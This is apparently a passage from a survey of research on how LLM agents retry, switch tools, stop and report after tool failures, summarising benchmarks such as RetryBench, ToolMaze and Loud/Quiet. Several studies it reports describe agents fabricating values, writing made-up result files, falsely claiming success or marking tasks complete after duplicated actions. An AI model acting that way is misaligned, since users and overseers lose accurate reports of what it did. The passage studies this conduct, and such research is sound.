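*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a retry is safe. In each test, a call has timed out and a lookup has returned "not found". The four simulated tasks are to start an automated build, open an issue, publish a release and post a review comment, each exactly once. The model makes a single decision, and the simulator replays it in three situations consistent with what the model saw. The table shows how many times the action ends up happening.

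| Decision | Original ended without effect | Original still running | Original worked but is not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry without it | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or leave unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and mark as complete | 0 | 1 | 1 |

RetryBench separately scores whether a retry was permitted, how many effects had settled (the counts in the table), and whether the task was completed. A retry is permitted if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence proves that the original call ended without an effect and can't take effect later. Completion requires exactly one effect and a status of complete. In the first situation, a retry without the key produces the right count but still fails on permission, because the model couldn't know which situation it was in. Leaving the matter unresolved avoids duplicates but never completes the task.

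The completion score doesn't measure whether the model had grounds for marking the task complete, so stopping earns full credit in two of the three situations, even though the model would be guessing. This didn't affect the results, because no model stopped in any of the 1,728 decisions.

Of those decisions, 960 tested the wording of the prompt. The prompt gave the valid original key and explained what it guaranteed, and in most versions one extra line mentioned a second, invalid key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time under every wording.

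Under the "Candidate" wording, Luna retried with the invalid key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. Each retry causes a duplicate in two of the three situations and happens to work in the third, so a test that used only the third would count all 11 as successes. Three further phrasings of each kind gave 27 of 120 against 113 of 120, so one unlucky phrase is unlikely to explain the difference. Luna may have read the name "recovery key" as a suggestion to use the key.

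The other 768 decisions tested the order of the options. These prompts offered no key and didn't explain how reliable the lookup was. Terra and an older model, GPT-5.4, retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list. When "retry" came later, Terra retried in 281 of 288 decisions. Liu and colleagues don't call these retries errors, because the prompt didn't mention that a lookup could be out of date, but they do suggest that Terra's perfect score in the wording test depended on having a key and an explanation of it.

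These results come from four artificial tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, and good single decisions may not carry over to whole runs. Sol duplicated actions in 65% of Li's episodes where the original request was still in progress, though few of the actions there accepted an idempotency key.

### Checking before every retry

A harness can also control retries instead of leaving them to the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool, that checks the state before retrying. The paper covers four failure modes: a timeout after the request was sent, a change that isn't visible yet, a change that only partly succeeds, and a conflict with someone else's recent change.

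After an ambiguous response, the wrapper waits and then runs a check written for that task. If the check finds the intended result, the wrapper reports success. If the result is absent, it retries with the same idempotency key. If the check is inconclusive, it tries again until it reaches its limit. The check has to cover the whole result, such as an invoice's number and amount, because a half-finished record would pass a check that only tests whether the record exists.

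The researchers ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At each of three fault levels, they ran each task 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it, for a total of 300 runs.

| Task and fault level | Success, without → with wrapper | Runs with duplicates, without → with wrapper |
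|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

The comparison favors the wrapper, because the runs without it used a prompt instructing the agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. It therefore measures the harm of blind retrying, which a model might not do without that prompt. The reduction in duplicates has a p-value below 0.05 in only four of the six settings, although the paper calls it significant in all six. For task success, the p-value is below 0.05 only in the customer task at the high fault level.

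In a separate run of the customer task, a version that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time and produced duplicates in 20% of runs. The full wrapper succeeded about 72% of the time and produced duplicates in 28% of runs, while blind retrying succeeded 58% of the time and produced duplicates in 42%. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking, and the retry adds little or may hurt.

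A wrapper can also make a careful model less careful. Li tested one that told the model it would check before any identical retry. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator for help less often. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% in episodes where the original request was still in progress, which the wrapper's check couldn't detect either.

### What the agent can truthfully say

If the checks are inconclusive, the agent doesn't know whether it paid the supplier, and "I could not confirm whether the payment went through" may be the only true thing it can report. If it wrongly reports that the payment failed, the user may pay again by hand, without the original key, and if it wrongly reports success, the supplier stays unpaid.

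The harness can prevent the model from saying that the outcome is unknown. In the algorithm printed in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, the wrapper doesn't show ambiguous states to the model, and it returns "failure" if its check is still inconclusive at the limit. A model that faithfully passed this on would tell the user that the payment had failed, even though it may have gone through.

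*KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling business agents, avoids this by recording "Unknown" as a separate outcome. It changes the record to "Committed" only when matching evidence from the service shows that the action took effect. It also distinguishes a request that was never sent from one with no known effect. If the harness can show that it never sent the request, the agent should simply say that it didn't make the payment.

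Agents in Li's experiment ended each episode by reporting a status and listing any actions whose outcome was uncertain. Of 1,279 episodes in the main test that contained a duplicate, 90% ended with the status "completed", and in 80% the agent also listed nothing as uncertain. These figures don't measure lying, because in some of these episodes the network delivered a single request twice and the service reported success, so the agent had nothing to notice. In the others, the agent had received a timeout or an error, and it could have reported the failed call and the retry even if it didn't know about the duplicate. A successful retry shows that the second payment went through, but not whether the first did.

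A useful report would therefore give the user enough information to find out whether the call worked: "The request to pay the supplier $500 timed out at 14:05. No payment was listed at 14:10, but one may still appear, so please check before paying again." If the request carried a key, the agent should include the key and its expiry time, because someone can safely repeat the same request with that key until it expires.

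## How the model chooses between retrying, changing the call and stopping

Once the harness passes an error to the model, the model can give up on a call that would have worked if retried, or keep calling a tool that will never work. A model that treats every error the same way will do well on either temporary or permanent failures and badly on the other, so a useful test has to include both.

Woo and colleagues ran such a test on six open models (models that anyone can download and run) with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They wrote 60 scenarios around simple lookup tools, such as flight and parcel trackers, and gave each scenario three versions, each with a different type of error. The model was supposed to repeat the call after a transient error, correct it after a fixable error (which names the value to change), and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable error. They left out ambiguous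 errors because these have no single right response.

The table shows how often each model chose correctly when the error simply arrived as the tool's result, with no advice attached.

| Model | Transient: repeated the call | Fixable: corrected the call | Unrecoverable: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 13% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 80% | 100% |
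| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 38% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 2% |

Five of the six models stopped every time they should have, but this is weak evidence that they could all recognise a permanent failure. Qwen3-8B, for example, almost never responded correctly to the other two kinds of error. Llama-3.1-8B kept calling whatever the error was. Only Gemma clearly separated fixable errors from unrecoverable ones, but it repeated few of the calls that needed repeating. Two 32-billion-parameter models scored 32% and 42% on transient errors, no better than the best of the smaller models.

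### Retry, switch or stop

In real tasks, the model may also be able to switch to another tool that does the same job. ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, has 400 tasks, such as finding a share price and converting it to euros, built from 270 simulated tools. A quarter of the tasks are single chains of calls with no alternatives. In another quarter, one step has a direct substitute. The rest have either alternative routes of several calls each or several branching points.

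Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults. Two faults are signalled by an error, either one such as a 503 on the first call only or one such as a 404 or 403 on every call. The other two are silent and return damaged data, either once or every time. The damage is meant to be obvious to a careful reader, for example a confirmed booking with no booking number.

The main score is the share of tasks the agent handles correctly. Correct handling means retrying after a transient fault and, after a permanent one, switching tools or (in a single chain) stopping. The table gives this score for four of the nine models, with an ordinary prompt and with one that warns about tool failures and describes what to do.

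| Model | No fault | Signalled, transient | Signalled, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% → 76% | 27% → 40% | 6% → 28% | 6% → 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% → 65% | 30% → 43% | 7% → 43% | 9% → 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 68% → 71% | 35% → 47% | 12% → 26% | 10% → 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 60% → 66% | 33% → 37% | 8% → 15% | 9% → 17% |

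A second score, the recovery rate, is the share of runs encountering the fault in which the agent retried, switched or stopped as it should have, even if it failed the task for another reason. With the warning, the average recovery rate over all nine models was 81% for signalled transient faults and 38% for signalled permanent ones. For silent faults, it was 54 points lower for transient faults and 21 points lower for permanent ones. The second gap is smaller mainly because the rate for signalled permanent faults was already low.

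Success rates after permanent faults differed widely between tasks that required switching tools and tasks that required stopping, which the averages don't show. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 68% of the tasks where the failed tool had a direct substitute, but in 5% of the single-chain tasks, where it had to stop. Sonnet 4.6's rates were 55% and 6%. None of the nine models handled more than 9% of the single-chain tasks correctly.

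The ordinary prompt is partly responsible, because it tells the model to complete every part of the task and never mentions stopping. The warning prompt tells the model to stop and report the failed step if no available approach works. With that prompt, Gemini's score on the single chains rose from 9% to 60%, and DeepSeek's rose from 5% to 39%. Sonnet reached only 21%, so this instruction was not enough for every model.

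The benchmark also defines stopping strictly. An agent fails if it calls a later tool in the chain after the permanent fault, even if it tells the user in its final message exactly which step failed. A low score is therefore evidence that the agent carried on, but not that it misreported the result. Some users would want the remaining steps done anyway.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one tool in a single chain returned damaged data every time. One model concluded that the damage was permanent and stopped. Another recognised that the data was corrupt but called the next tool anyway. Better detection alone would not have helped the second model, because it had already detected the fault.

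### Noticing and acting, scored separately

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) scored the two steps separately. Its benchmark, usually called Loud/Quiet, has 24 tasks with several user requests each, in simulated settings such as a file system and a travel booking service. A single fault appears partway through each task. It is either a fault that produces an error message (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter) or a value altered without one. Another model then reads the agent's next words and judges whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

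Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and in 58.8% of trials with an altered value. They also reported one in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded and nobody had altered anything, so some of the reports in the altered-value trials probably came from general suspicion. But some altered values were hard to catch, because a list with one item missing may look normal, like the 100 rows in the sales example.

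The judge reads only what the agent wrote, so the measure counts an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it as one that missed it. This limits the measure's use for studying honest reporting. The judge's labels also differed from a human coder's in about one trial in seven.

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning version (which works through the problem at length first) and an ordinary version from the same family. The reasoning versions treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds recovered about equally often. Three pairs are too few to conclude much about reasoning models, particularly as the Qwen pair accounts for much of both differences. But the result counts against assuming that a model that deliberates longer will check its tools more carefully.

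For the Claude pair, Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check briefly whether each result was what it expected. The detection rate for altered values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. This seems to conflict with ToolMaze, where the warning helped a lot. But ToolMaze's damaged values were more obviously wrong, and its prompt specified what to look for and what to do next. A general request to check may be too vague.

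### Where the error appears in the conversation

The same error text can lead the model to different choices depending on where it appears in the conversation. A conversation consists of user turns, model turns and turns that hold tool results. Woo and colleagues compared five ways of presenting a failure, which they call C0 to C4.

| Form | The failed call and its result | Added text |
|---|---|---|
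| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool result |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance, normally at the end of the user's request |
| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance in a new user turn after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user turn |

The note restates the call, its arguments and the error. The guidance is one sentence indicating the right action, for example that the failure is temporary and the same call should work. These experiments therefore measure whether a model follows correct advice, not whether it can diagnose the failure itself, which the first table covers.

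Putting the advice in the tool result (C1) worked for some models but not others. It raised the share of transiently failed calls that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B repeated from 33% to 100%, but Qwen3-8B's share rose only from 0% to 8%. With C2, all six models made the right call at least 98% of the time after transient and fixable errors. The guidance was important. When the researchers moved the note but left out the guidance, Qwen2.5-7B stopped correctly after only 30% of unrecoverable errors, down from 100%.

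C2's one serious flaw was that Llama-3.1-8B, which had rarely stopped before, now never stopped. In 55 of 60 runs with an unrecoverable error, it called the same tool until it reached the turn limit. Adding "Do not call any tool again" still produced 0 correct stops out of 60. But when the researchers kept the failed exchange in the conversation and put a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

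The follow-up tested 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on new scenarios. The clearest case was Llama-3.3-70B, which stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when the conversation was left alone (C0), 2% when the failed exchange was removed (C2), and 100% when the exchange stayed and the advice came in a new user turn (C3). For Llama-3.1-8B, a new user turn without the failed exchange (C4) didn't help either, which suggests that this model needs both the new turn and the failed exchange.

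Across all models and errors, C3 beat C2 by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. Almost all of that advantage comes from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and without them the difference is close to zero. Even Llama-3.1-8B did worse with C3 after transient failures, repeating 82% of the failed calls compared with 100% with C2. A developer would have to test the form on the model they use.

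The earlier scenarios were short and artificial. The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in six real sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent, and had one model from each size group choose the next action. The two models chose correctly in about 21% and 23% of cases with C0, and in 56% and 58% with C3. Even with C3, which told them what to do, they chose wrongly in more than two in five cases. The scoring was also generous, because a response with several calls counted as correct if any one call was correct.

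### When software has to choose the advice

The researchers knew which kind of error they had inserted in those experiments, but a real system has to identify it. Woo and colleagues built a layer that looks for error flags and standard error wording, classifies the failure and presents it to the model in the C3 form. The layer is part of the inference engine, the program that runs the model, though a harness could make the same changes.

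On ToolMaze's single-chain tasks with signalled errors, the layer raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion.

For the smaller models, nearly all of the gain came from transient faults, where the pass rate rose from 3% to 28%. On permanent faults it rose only from 48% to 51%. The starting rates of 3% and 48% seem to reflect the habit shown in the first table of giving up after any error, since a model that does this passes only when stopping is correct.

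The layer attached no guidance to 66.3% of ToolMaze's signalled errors, the right guidance to 29.8% and the wrong guidance to 3.9%. In every wrong case it classified a permanent error as transient, which encourages useless retries. The researchers also tested a client (the software that calls the model) with access to the exact type of each fault, and it beat the layer by 16.8 points for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger. This client put its advice in the tool result, the weaker position in the earlier experiments, so accurate information about the fault may matter more than where the model reads it. But the comparison changed both the accuracy and the position, so it can't show which matters more.

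On Loud/Quiet the layer made no measurable difference. The score changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. The client with exact fault information did no better, so poor classification doesn't explain this.

A more likely explanation is that Loud/Quiet left the layer little room to improve the results. It scores the final state of a whole task, which one better decision may not change. In Kraishan's runs, two attempts at the same task with no fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout or a renamed parameter matched a fault-free run about 59% of the time, so those faults had little visible effect. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9%, but the layer treats that fault as ambiguous and gives no advice about it.

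### A coding agent without access

The last experiment by Woo and colleagues is small, but it comes closest to the 403 in the sales example. Qwen Code had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check the file with tests. In one version, the service refused every request with a 403 and a message that a token was required, so the agent could only produce a result file by making up the data. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each did six tasks with the layer on and the same six with it off.

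| | Qwen3-8B, layer off | Qwen3-32B, layer off | Both models, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reported the access problem | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Runs that wrote a made-up result file | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Average requests to the service | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1 |

With the layer off, the agents received several refusals in an average run, so the error very likely reached the model. The reporting percentages also overstate how often the agents reported failure honestly. The researchers first counted reports by keyword and then read all 24 final messages. Seven messages from the runs without the layer had counted as reports. One claimed that the tests had passed after the agent added an authorization header, and another only listed possible causes. Two more admitted the error but left a made-up file in the folder. Only three of the twelve runs had a plain report and no invented data.

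With the layer on, all 12 messages reported the 403 error and none claimed success, although one also included a guess that the server might not be running. The guidance told the models that retrying couldn't fix the problem and that they should tell the user what happened, so the experiment shows that these two models followed a correct instruction to be honest about this error. It doesn't show that they would have worked out the right response without the guidance, or that they would avoid inventing data after an error the layer couldn't classify.

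The layer had mixed effects on temporary failures. When the service failed twice with a 503 and then recovered, Qwen3-32B passed all six tasks with the layer and three without it. Qwen3-8B passed two with the layer and three without it.

These delivery results all come from open models in three families, and most come from synthetic scenarios. The tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most likely next token. This makes the comparisons exactly repeatable, but most products add some randomness, and nobody has tested the forms with it. The tools in the controlled scenarios only read data. Advice to repeat a call would be dangerous after a payment timed out, and the layer doesn't check for that.

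### Repeating useless calls and giving up early

Kraishan found that after a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault. Agents made three identical calls in a row in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials, so a loop detector that looks for identical calls would miss most sequences of repeated calls to the same tool.

It isn't clear how many of the sequences were futile, because an agent that opens three files in a row also calls the same tool three times, and the study has no matching figure for fault-free trials. The 15-call limit allows a rough comparison. Agents reached it in 23.2% of fault-free trials and in 24.8% to 31.7% of trials with a fault, so most runs that hit the limit probably would have hit it without the fault.

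One possible cause of repetition is the record of the failed call in the conversation. Woo and colleagues cite Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studied very small models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters. A record of the failed call raised the chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. A description of the failure written by the software removed about three quarters of that increase. The models repeated the call most often when they retried without the failed attempt in the conversation. In the larger models that Woo and colleagues tested, the record usually made the failed call less likely, but made it more likely in about 12% of cases. Simply deleting failed calls therefore looks like bad advice for tiny models, and the Llama results show that it can harm larger ones even when a note describes the failure.

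ToolMaze offers some evidence about stronger models, but its recovery cost is easy to misread. For a successful run, the cost is

1 − (fewest calls needed / calls actually made),

counting from the first faulty response. An agent that makes eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5. A failed run always has a cost of 1, even if the agent stopped immediately. Zhu and colleagues take the high costs as a sign that agents waste many calls. The costs are highest where agents mostly fail, however, so they can't show whether those agents looped or gave up.

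The recovery rates show more clearly when agents give up too early. When a tool in a single chain failed once with a signalled error, the agent only had to call it again. Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 44% of these runs with the ordinary prompt and in 93% with the warning that tools might fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 89% to 97%. Sonnet was evidently able to retry but usually didn't without the warning. In one of the benchmark's published examples, a model got an error from a date converter and never called it again. In another, one source of a share price failed permanently, and the model abandoned the task without trying the other source.

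Larger models may be only slightly better at recovering from faults. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point rise in success on fault-free tasks but only a 5-point rise in the recovery rate. This trend is rough because it rests on six models from different companies, which differ in more than size.

Agents can also stop too early, or run out of turns, when no tool has reported an error. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) examined 142 failed runs by the OpenAI models GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. Turn or token limits caused 45% of GPT-4.1's failures in a set of retail tasks. In some of those runs, the agent called the same product lookup repeatedly to collect more data, so a high number of repeated calls doesn't always mean the agent is retrying futilely.

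In a medical task set, a records tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and the agents often continued as if it were complete. Song and colleagues changed the tool to also return the total number of records and the number retrieved so far. In 30 tasks with GPT-4.1, failures to collect all the necessary data fell from ten to none. Four runs then failed because the agent read so many records that it reached its limit.

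## What agents report after a tool fails

An agent can report a failure truthfully or falsely regardless of how well it handled it. Three experiments from 2026 examined these reports, and their results seem to conflict. When a tool openly returned an error, one team found no dishonest reports. Another found false answers in 6% to 15% of runs, depending on the error, and a third found false claims of success in 23% of replies.

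The three teams set quite different tasks. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model to look up a single value that the tool never supplied. Kaynar and colleagues made one call fail in the middle of a longer task that the agent could still complete. Zhu and colleagues, in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave the model a request and a failed result and scored its one reply. (This is not the team that built ToolMaze.)

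| | Sethi and colleagues | Kaynar and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Look up one value | 30 tasks needing 2 to 7 tool calls or more | Reply to a request after a failed call |
| Could the agent still succeed? | No | Yes, by retrying or by another route | No |
| Failures | 2 types declared, 6 silent | 7 types declared, 2 silent | All visible |
| Models | Mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Six, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra |
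| What counts as false | An unsupported value, or a false reason for withholding it | A final answer with a wrong or unsupported value | An unsupported claim that an action or task succeeded |
| Who judged | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | People |
| Overall rate | 14.1% | 17.3% | 22.8% |

### A value the tool never returned

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 queries about fictional company systems, such as a request for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The model had to call the tool on its first turn and could make further calls on the next two. Every call returned the same unusable result, so retrying couldn't help, and the right answer was always that the lookup had failed.

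The judge sorted the replies into four groups. An honest report withholds the value and gives the real reason. A fabrication gives a value without a warning, while a hedged answer includes a warning. An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances" when the agent has a tool described as providing them. The dishonest rate is the share of all replies that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals.

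The main results cover 688 of the 1,024 queries. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's described purpose, so a model that declined for that reason was telling the truth, but the judge often marked these refusals as unfaithful. A person who checked a sample found that all ten such labels in it were wrong.

When instructed in a short prompt to base its answer on the value the tool returned, the model gave dishonest replies in 97 of 688 cases (14.1%). All but one were fabrications. The table shows the rates by type of failure, each based on 86 replies. The neutral prompt leaves out the instruction to rely on the tool's value.

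| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Prompt to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| "OK", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| "OK", value replaced by garbled text | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| "OK", outdated or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| "OK", needed field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| "OK", no data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| "OK", cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
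| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The two zeros come from 172 replies in total, so the true rate could be as high as about 2%. That is still far below the rate for silent failures. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate of dishonest replies depends almost entirely on whether the tool declares the failure.

The study counts two different kinds of reply as fabrication. One is an invented balance, such as $4,182.30. The other repeats the damaged content as if it were the answer, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!" A user who reads that the balance is "[REDACTED]" will probably realise that something went wrong, but nothing about $4,182.30 looks suspicious. The published rates combine the two, so 45.3% is best read as how often the model failed to say that the lookup had failed. It may have invented a balance much less often.

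The same problem makes it hard to tell whether the model noticed the failure. A model that copies "[REDACTED]" into its answer has read it but may not have treated it as a failure. Inventing a number instead looks more dishonest, but the model could also have ignored a placeholder it didn't understand. Only one of 5,111 replies was hedged, so when the model passed on a bad value, it almost never warned the user that the value might be wrong.

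Instructing the agent to rely on the tool also seems to increase fabrication somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall rate was 10.2% with the neutral prompt, 14.1% with the instruction, and 12.1% with a more strongly worded instruction. These differences are small relative to the uncertainty, since the 95% interval around 14.1% runs from 8% to 21%. In three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open OpenAI models, fabrication was 6 to 17 percentage points higher with the ordinary instruction than with the neutral prompt. The judge comes from the same family as the main model, and one human annotator checked its labels on 30 replies.

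### What framework prompts say about failed tools

Many developers use a framework, a ready-made harness with its own standing instructions for the model, rather than writing the whole prompt themselves. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks, each at a fixed version. None specified what the model should do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result.

They then ran the test with three of these prompts. The dishonest rate was 12.1% with the prompt from smolagents (a framework by the AI company Hugging Face), 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 24.7% with CrewAI's. The smolagents run used the same procedure and 688 queries as the run that produced the 14.1% rate above, so its prompt did no worse than the researchers' own.

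CrewAI's 24.7% isn't comparable with the 14.1% because, for CrewAI and LlamaIndex, the researchers replayed a finished tool call to the model, collected a single reply, and included the queries outside the tool's purpose. CrewAI's fabrications alone came to 24.6%, so mislabelled refusals don't explain its high rate.

The frameworks' published prompts suggest what the models read, although the audit may have used different versions. The default prompt in Hugging Face's *Building good agents* includes the line "Don't give up!" and offers the model a reward of $1,000,000 for a correct solution. It also forbids repeating a call with the same parameters, which prevents useless retries after a 403 but rules out the retry that a 503 needs. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a search finds nothing and a broader search then succeeds. None of the examples ends with the agent telling the user that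 it failed.

The prompt in LlamaIndex's *ReActAgent* allows two endings, one of which begins "I cannot answer the question with the provided tools." But the prompt doesn't connect this ending to a failed call or a damaged result, so a model that receives "OK" and "[REDACTED]" has to infer that the ending applies.

Sethi and colleagues report the highest rate for the prompt with the firmest demand for a final answer. A user's partly edited copy of CrewAI's prompt file, posted to the company's forum in *CrewAI Slices, Prompts and Control*, has similar wording. If the framework forces an agent to finish, the model must ignore all previous instructions, stop using tools and return its "absolute BEST Final answer". An agent forced to finish after a failed lookup is thus clearly instructed to answer, but not to report the failure. LlamaIndex's lower rate in the same replay test is consistent with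 the idea that giving agents an alternative to answering helps, but the two prompts differ in too many other ways to show this.

CrewAI's *Customizing Prompts* lists error handling among the parts of its prompt system, and the forum copy contains messages that pass an error's text to the model or tell it to try a different input. These messages help the agent notice a failure and recover from it, but they don't cover what it should tell the user. *Customizing Prompts* also warns that CrewAI adds default instructions developers might not know about. A developer could therefore write a careful prompt about honest reporting without realising that the framework has added a demand for an answer.

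### A failure in the middle of a longer task

Kaynar and colleagues made one particular call fail partway through a task, so the agent had work to do before and after the failure. A task might involve reading files, querying a database and calculating a total, with a limit of 20 steps. Temporary faults had a 50% chance of clearing at each retry, persistent faults never cleared, and every task had another route to the right answer. Each of the four agents did 525 runs with a fault.

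The last column below, calculated from the others, shows how often the user got a false answer when the agent didn't produce a correct one.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of runs without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
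| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| All | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek, but when Haiku didn't recover, it was slightly more likely to give the user a wrong answer than to report the failure. So an agent's success rate is a poor guide to how it will report its failures.

The type of fault made a large difference too.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
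|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Non-zero exit code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data was the worst fault for all four agents, including DeepSeek, which fabricated in 27% of those runs. The 38.3% figure is probably an underestimate for agents that really received incomplete data, because the fault had nothing to remove in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for instance when the call returned a single row.

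The type of fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model about 4%. Kaynar and colleagues emphasise that the fault explains 1.6 times as much as the model, but most of the variation comes from something else, such as the particular task or chance. A developer who knows the fault and the model still couldn't predict with any confidence whether a given run will end in a false answer.

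### Retries and the content of the response

Agents might make things up because many retries have filled the conversation with errors and used up most of the steps. To test this, the researchers counted how often an agent retried the same visibly failing call in runs with a persistent fault.

| Retries of the failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
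| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The agents that retried most fabricated least, which is strong evidence against the guess. But this doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest. Partial data arrives as a successful response, so the agent sees no failed call to retry, and those runs generally fall into the top row whatever the agent does. They probably account for more than half of the fabrications in that row. When Kaynar and colleagues looked only at refused access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

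For partial and malformed data, they instead counted how often the agent repeated the affected call. In 554 of 609 runs it did so at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. This is the main evidence for what they call silent ingestion, where an agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives it. The other 55 runs were too few to tell whether repeating the call would have helped.

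A separate experiment tested the effect of the tool's response more directly. It kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same and varied only whether the tool returned misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or a statement that the data was unavailable.

| What came back | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
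| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents honestly reported failure about as often when they got a denial instead of partial data. The change was mostly that correct answers replaced wrong ones, presumably because a clear refusal led agents to look for another source. So the partial data misled the user and also kept the agent from completing a task it otherwise could have.

The empty result, like the partial data, has no error attached, yet its fabrication rate is much closer to the denial's. This suggests that the missing error signal is only part of the problem, and that it matters more whether the response contains something that could pass for an answer. The figures from Sethi and colleagues fit this quite well. Their rates for silent failures ranged from 3.5% to 45.3%, and were highest where the tool replaced the value with a placeholder or garbled text. They never tested "[REDACTED]"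 in a response marked as an error, so their experiment alone can't separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the content.

The effect of what the tool returned also varied between models. DeepSeek fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated almost as often with a denial (33%) as with partial data (37%).

### Without written reasoning, and with permission to repair

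The agents normally wrote out a chain of thought before each action. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% and honest failures fell from 37% to 29%. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so the reasoning had led agents to admit failure more often instead of fabricating an answer, without helping them finish more tasks.

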